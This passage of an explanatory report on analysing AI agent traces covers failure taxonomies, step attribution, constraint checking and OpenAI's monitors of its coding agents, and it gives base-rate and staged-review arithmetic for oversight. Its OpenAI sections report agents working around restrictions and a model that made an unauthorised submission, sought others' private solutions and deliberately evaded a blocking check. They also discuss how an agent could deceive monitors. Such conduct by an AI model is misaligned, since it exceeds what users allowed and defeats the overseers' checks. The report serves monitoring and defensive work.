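The next step turns the codebook into numbers. A model marks each category as present or absent in each trace, and also marks whether related categories occur together. Lu and colleagues then fit a statistical model that predicts failure from these marks. For a yes-or-no outcome, such a model usually has the form

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{failure})}{P(\text{success})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \dots + \beta_nx_n$$

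where $x_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. A positive coefficient $\beta_i$ means that the feature goes with failure.

In the web-browsing runs, clicking a visible control on the page was associated with success (coefficient −2.59), while clicking a control and then declaring the task finished without checking the result was associated with failure (+3.28). Lu and colleagues conclude that clicking is harmless in itself, and that good runs differ from bad ones in whether the agent verifies the state of the task before it finishes.

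If the model has the form above, the first coefficient divides the odds of failure by about 13 and the second multiplies them by about 27. A run with both features then has about twice the odds of failure of an otherwise identical run with neither, ignoring any separate coefficient for finishing without a check.

The result may overstate how much checking would help. Losing track of the task may cause an agent both to fail and to skip checking. The model that marked the traces could also see how they ended, so it may have been more likely to write "without verification" where a run had visibly gone wrong. Lu and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory.

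The customer-service runs are closer to the refund shop. In the successful runs, the agent established who the customer was, what the records contained and the payment's status before it took an irreversible action, while in the failed ones it often did so afterwards. This order resembles the shop's own rules, but the evidence for it is weak. On 792 of these runs, the features improved the model's fit by only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fit to 170 runs reached 0.62, but it used 36 features, enough to pick up a good deal of chance variation in so few runs.

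### Forecasts from the first half of a run

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the codebook can give early warning. They built codebooks from training runs, cut every trace to its first half, had a model mark the categories in that half, and trained a classifier to predict the outcome. The table gives the AUROC on unseen runs when GPT-5 marked the categories, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

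| Method | Customer service | Web browsing | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 predicts the outcome directly, after a few examples | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Classifier with a simple codebook | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Classifier with AutoTraceGT's codebook | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Classifier with both codebooks | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The codebook helps most with web browsing. On coding, GPT-5 did best when it simply predicted the outcome. On customer service, AutoTraceGT's codebook alone did worse than the simple one with all four models that Lu and colleagues tried. Grouping the half-traces by text similarity, which doesn't require a language model to read them, reached 0.69 on customer service.

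A forecast of 0.67 is too weak to justify stopping a customer's refund. The test also gave the classifier exactly half of each run, but nobody knows during a live run when it is half over. The paper recommends AutoTraceGT for analysing collections of traces afterwards, because it makes many model calls for each trace.

### Fixed lists of failures

A fixed taxonomy applies the same list of failure types everywhere, so shops can compare their failures, which is hard when each one makes a codebook from its own traces.

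*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) introduced the best-known one, MAST, for multi-agent systems. Human experts read 150 traces closely and identified 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the work. The modes include disobeying the task specification, ignoring another agent's input and stopping too early. The accompanying dataset has more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven frameworks.

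*TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, ICML 2026) classifies failures by the ability the agent lacked. It sorts failures in about 10,000 traces, from seven models on four benchmarks, into three categories: action–plan failures, monitoring failures and outcome evaluation failures. "Monitoring" here means monitoring by the agent itself. Each type of failure corresponds to skills such as keeping track of the state of a task, correcting its own mistakes or following a policy.

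The two lists suit different decisions. A company that splits refunds between an eligibility agent and a payment agent can use MAST to check whether the agents ignore each other's messages. Several of MAST's failure modes can't occur in the shop's current system because it has only one agent. TRACE's categories are more useful to someone who trains models, since each corresponds to an ability that training could improve.

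Both lists give a prominent place to checking the work, and separate evidence supports this. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to an agent running on three models and compared failed traces with successful ones. "Incorrect verification", in which the agent approves faulty output, showed the largest gap for every model:

| Model | Share of failed traces | Share of successful traces |
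|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Some of this gap follows from the definition, because an agent can approve faulty output only when there is some, and failed runs contain more of it. With GPT-OSS-120B, half of the successful runs also received the label, so an alarm based on it would flag them too.

### How far to trust a model's labels

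People who applied MAST agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 out of 1. But a language model labeled most of the dataset. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, which distributes labels for 1,242 of the traces, lists OpenAI's o1 as the annotator.

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites the original check on the model's labels, which agreed with the experts' 94% of the time. The kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still good at 0.77. The two figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, presumably because most failure modes are absent from most traces. In *Ask Your Advisor*'s own check of 40 failed traces, the model and a human reviewer chose the same main label for 35.

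AutoTraceGT's evaluation also relies on a model's judgement, since it used GPT-5 to decide whether the codebook's categories matched the experts'. Two people repeated this for 100 pairs of categories. Their kappa was 0.74 with each other and 0.66 and 0.76 with GPT-5, so the model agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. Its errors were mostly missed matches that the people had seen.

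Language models judge fine distinctions less reliably. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several judge models the same final responses and correct answers, and found that the models disagreed about the detailed cause of failure. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models labelled whole traces of debates between agents. The models could sometimes identify broad categories, but struggled to tie a failure to a particular turn or to tell whether a later reply had corrected an earlier mistake.

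This is a reason for the shop to ask narrow questions rather than open ones. "Did the agent tell the customer something that no tool returned? Quote it" is easier to answer and check than "Which of these 14 things went wrong?" The shop should also have two people label the same hundred or so traces before it trusts a model's counts, and repeat this when it changes that model.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

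A label gives the kind of failure, but a developer who wants to repair the agent also needs to know where the run went wrong. Suppose the shop refunds purchases within 30 days of delivery, and a customer with a valid claim gets this run:

1. `authenticate` confirms who she is.
2. `get_order` opens order 4471, because the agent has swapped two digits.
3. `get_order` opens order 4417, the right one.
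4. `check_eligibility` receives the date of purchase instead of the date of delivery, and returns "not eligible".
5. `notify` tells her that she will get no refund.

The failure becomes visible at step 5, and its cause is step 4. The first mistake is at step 2, but the agent corrected it at step 3, so repairing it would not have helped her.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. Barke and colleagues work backwards from the bad ending to the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. Both definitions select step 4 here, but annotators can apply them differently. In a trace from an older dataset, Who&When, the annotators marked an error that the system later recovered from, but Barke and colleagues marked a later step, where the system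 invented a file path and never recovered.

*DeFA* (2026) first draws a graph of how errors spread from step to step. It then uses a language model to judge explicitly, for each plausible cause, whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point and whether the run would have succeeded if it had. In one example, an agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the wrong count. Both DeFA and the human annotators attribute the failure to step 16.

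In DeFA, the model predicts how the corrected run would go without executing it. The shop could instead execute it in a test copy of its systems, by restoring the run to its state before step 4, supplying the delivery date and letting the agent continue several times. If most of the continuations end in a refund, step 4 was the cause. This takes more computing time than asking a model, but the outcome is observed rather than predicted.

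Other methods don't need a judge. *Error Trace Regression* scores how far each step departs from healthy runs and uses the scores to estimate where a run became likely to fail. Like all anomaly scores, these can miss harmful steps that are common. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that a reference set of successful runs also goes out of date as agents and tasks change, and that step-by-step human labels are expensive and often ambiguous.

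### Checking each step against explicit constraints

Barke and colleagues' system, AgentRx, gives the judge a list of specific faults to consider. A language model writes constraints from the tool descriptions, the company's policy and the trace itself. Each constraint has a guard, which determines the steps where the constraint applies, and an assertion, which must be true at those steps. Assertions are either short programs or questions for a model. The system checks every step and passes a log of the violations, with evidence, to the judge, which identifies the critical step and the type of failure.

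In one example, a shopping agent looks up a product and reports 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx writes a constraint that counts the options in the tool's result and compares the number with the agent's claim. For the refund run above, a constraint could require the date passed to `check_eligibility` to equal the delivery date that `get_order` returned.

The widely repeated claim that such checks improve failure localization by 23.6 percentage points comes from AgentRx. Microsoft's announcement of the system, *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, gives the same number. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covers 115 failed traces, and none of its main comparisons shows a gain of exactly that size. The next table compares a GPT-5 judge alone with the best result for a judge that also had the violation log.

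| Tasks | Traces | Right step: judge alone | Right step: with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail customer service | 29 | 32.2% | 54.0% |
| Flash, incident response | 42 | 80.9% | 81.8% |
| Magentic-One, web and file tasks, up to 50 steps | 27 | 42.0% | 46.9% |
| Magentic-One, all lengths | 44 | 31.8% | 27.3% |

The checks clearly helped only on the retail tasks, where the gain of 21.8 points is about six more traces out of 29. That gain comes from the best of several settings tried on the same traces. The paper's default way of judging reached 48.3%, and writing the constraints step by step, as a live monitor would have to, reached at most 41.4%.

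On the full set of web and file tasks, the judge did worse with the log. Those traces contain 6.7 failures on average, and Barke and colleagues acknowledge that weak or false violations can mislead the judge. A simpler explanation for the high scores on Flash, which was built to troubleshoot production incidents, is that its traces have a median of three steps, so the judge has few steps to check.

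AgentRx is more useful for showing a person where to start reading. On the retail tasks, the step it picked was within five steps of the right one in 84% of cases, compared with 67% for the judge alone. These traces had a median of 36 steps, so a developer would usually have to read about a third of the trace. The judge was worse at naming the type of failure, which it got right in 40% of these cases.

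### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

The evidence so far in this section comes from collections of a few dozen to about 10,000 traces. OpenAI has used language models to read far more traces. In March 2026 it described a monitor for the coding agents its staff use, and IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports the details.

The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It received the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results, and looked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's security rules. It reviewed each session within 30 minutes of it ending, assigned a category and a severity level, and sent suspicious cases to people. It covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest was in custom or local setups.

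Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of traces. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming. The agents were typically overzealous, trying to work around a restriction to finish what the user had asked for. In one case, the wording of OpenAI's own instructions had encouraged this. After OpenAI revised it, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

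The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only if the monitor would have recognised a case that warranted one. OpenAI says the monitor caught everything employees had reported separately, and more. Critics objected that this is a weak test, because employees report only what they notice, and an agent that set out to deceive the monitor would probably deceive them too. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but the company says the test was easier than real deployment in several respects.

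An OpenAI researcher who works on the monitor replied that any such attack would have to come from the model, whose reasoning was then easy to read and apparently hard for it to control, so the monitor should see the model planning the attack. The researcher also said that testing the monitor against deliberate evasion was a high priority, and that several monitors, including older models, read each trace, which reduces the risk that a model would cover for a copy of itself.

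That reply is reasonable as long as the reasoning remains readable, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported that its models' reasoning had become less monitorable. A monitor that depends on the reasoning then becomes less effective, and may raise fewer alerts even if the agents behave no better. Tool calls and their results are evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent writes about itself, so a company should test how well its monitor performs given only those.

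### Watching the run while it happens

Reviewing a session only after it ends is of limited use if the session lasts for days. OpenAI had this problem with the long-running model that made an unauthorised public submission. In its July 2026 account, the company says its safeguards had mostly judged one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones.

One incident shows why this was not enough. The model tried to obtain other participants' private solutions to a problem it had been set. An automatic check blocked its first attempt, and it then continued with steps that the check did not block. The model wrote openly, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was avoiding the check, so a reader of the whole trace would have easily recognised the intent.

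OpenAI suspended internal access and built a monitor that reads the path during the run. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then examines the trace and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This is quick, but it relies on the judgment of someone who wants the task finished, whereas the March system sent its more serious cases to safety and security staff.

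To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed what it calls a small set of internal environments in which the model had misbehaved before. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and the company judged every miss to be low in severity. It gives no counts, so readers can't calculate a detection rate. Some of the original misconduct may also not have recurred, because the model doesn't act identically on each replay. Since every environment came from a known incident, the test provides little evidence about new kinds of misconduct or how often the monitor interrupts harmless work. OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and says it has since tuned the monitor to interrupt less.

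The company restored limited access and, relying partly on the new monitor, reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed.

OpenAI also turned the incidents into evaluations, which are tests that a model must undergo before wider release. It reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, but gives no figures. The shop can do the same at little cost. When a reviewer confirms that an agent paid without a check, the shop can save the customer's request and the state of the records, remove personal details, and run every new version of the agent on the same case many times. Over time, the saved cases come to reflect the shop's real traffic, but they include only problems that someone has already found.

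### Few real cases among many alerts

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when serious cases are rare. Suppose a company has 10 million runs, of which 100 contain serious misconduct. Its monitor detects 90% of the serious cases and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other runs.

$$\text{real alerts} = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$$

$$\text{false alerts} = 9{,}999{,}900 \times 0.001 \approx 10{,}000$$

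Only 90 of about 10,090 alerts (0.9%) are real. At 20 minutes per trace, reading them all would take one person about 3,360 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million.

Catching more of the real cases hardly changes this. A monitor that caught all 100 would raise the share of alerts that are real from 0.9% to 1.0%. Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts but also causes the monitor to miss more real cases.

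OpenAI's figures suggest a high threshold for moderate alerts. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, about 1,000 alerts is at most one per 20,000 traces, or a twentieth of what the false-alarm rate in the example would produce. A small team can read 1,000 traces, but a monitor that misses most problems could produce as few alerts as a precise one.

The shop has an easier task because it has fewer runs. With 100,000 runs a month, ten of them dangerous, the same monitor would raise about 109 alerts, 9 of them real, and one person could read all 109 in a week.

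Reading a random sample of unflagged runs would reveal common problems the monitor misses, but not rare ones. In the large example, the monitor misses 10 serious cases, about one in a million unflagged runs. If reviewers read 1,000 of these runs and find nothing, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% are serious, a rate that would still allow up to about 30,000 cases in 10 million runs. To measure how well the monitor detects rare misconduct, a company has to plant known cases and count how many the monitor finds. The result holds for misconduct that resembles the planted cases.

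### Review in stages

The usual response to these numbers is to spend little on most traces and more on the suspicious ones. The company first applies cheap tests to every run, such as rule checks on single calls and scores for unusual paths. Suppose these tests select 95% of the serious cases and 5% of the rest. A language model then reads the selected traces with the same accuracy as before, and a stronger model, or several models, rereads the traces it flags. Suppose this last stage keeps 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones.

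| After this stage | Serious runs left | Other runs left | Share that are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Cheap tests | 95 | about 500,000 | 0.02% |
| First model | about 86 | about 500 | 15% |
| Second model | about 77 | about 50 | 61% |

People now have about 127 traces to read, which takes about 42 hours. The first stage also saves money. Lu and colleagues usually paid less than a cent per trace for open coding. At one cent each, reading all 10 million traces would cost $100,000, and reading only the selected ones would cost $5,000.

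The three stages miss more serious cases than the single monitor did (23 instead of 10), because every stage has to forward a case before it reaches a person. The first-stage tests matter most, since no later stage can recover a run that they discard, and they tend to discard misconduct made up of ordinary, permitted calls. The company should therefore also send a random share of all runs straight to the language model, and let some kinds of run, such as those with large payments, skip the first stage.

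The table also assumes that the stages make unrelated mistakes. A language model may flag the same harmless runs that a scoring program does. If the first model wrongly flagged 1% of the selected runs instead of 0.1%, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of its alerts would be real. Two models from the same family may also miss the same cases. The only way to find the true figures is to record which stages each confirmed case and false alarm passed through.

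A live monitor that reads the path after every action has many chances to raise a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per reading and 50 independent readings per run, about 5% of harmless runs would trigger an alarm. In the shop, that would interrupt thousands of customers a month.

It makes more sense to read the path just before actions that nobody can undo, because stopping the agent is most useful there. In the refund shop, the harness already blocks any payment without an eligibility check, so the monitor can check for problems the rules don't cover. For example, a customer might keep changing her account of what is wrong with the kettle until the agent accepts a reason that the policy allows. Every call in that run passes the rules, and the problem is visible only in the conversation. The harness could hold payments above a certain amount until the monitor has read the conversation,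 and send the doubtful ones to an employee.

The shop can issue smaller refunds immediately and review them after the run. It may lose the price of a kettle before the monitor flags a bad refund, and a false alarm takes a little of a reviewer's time.
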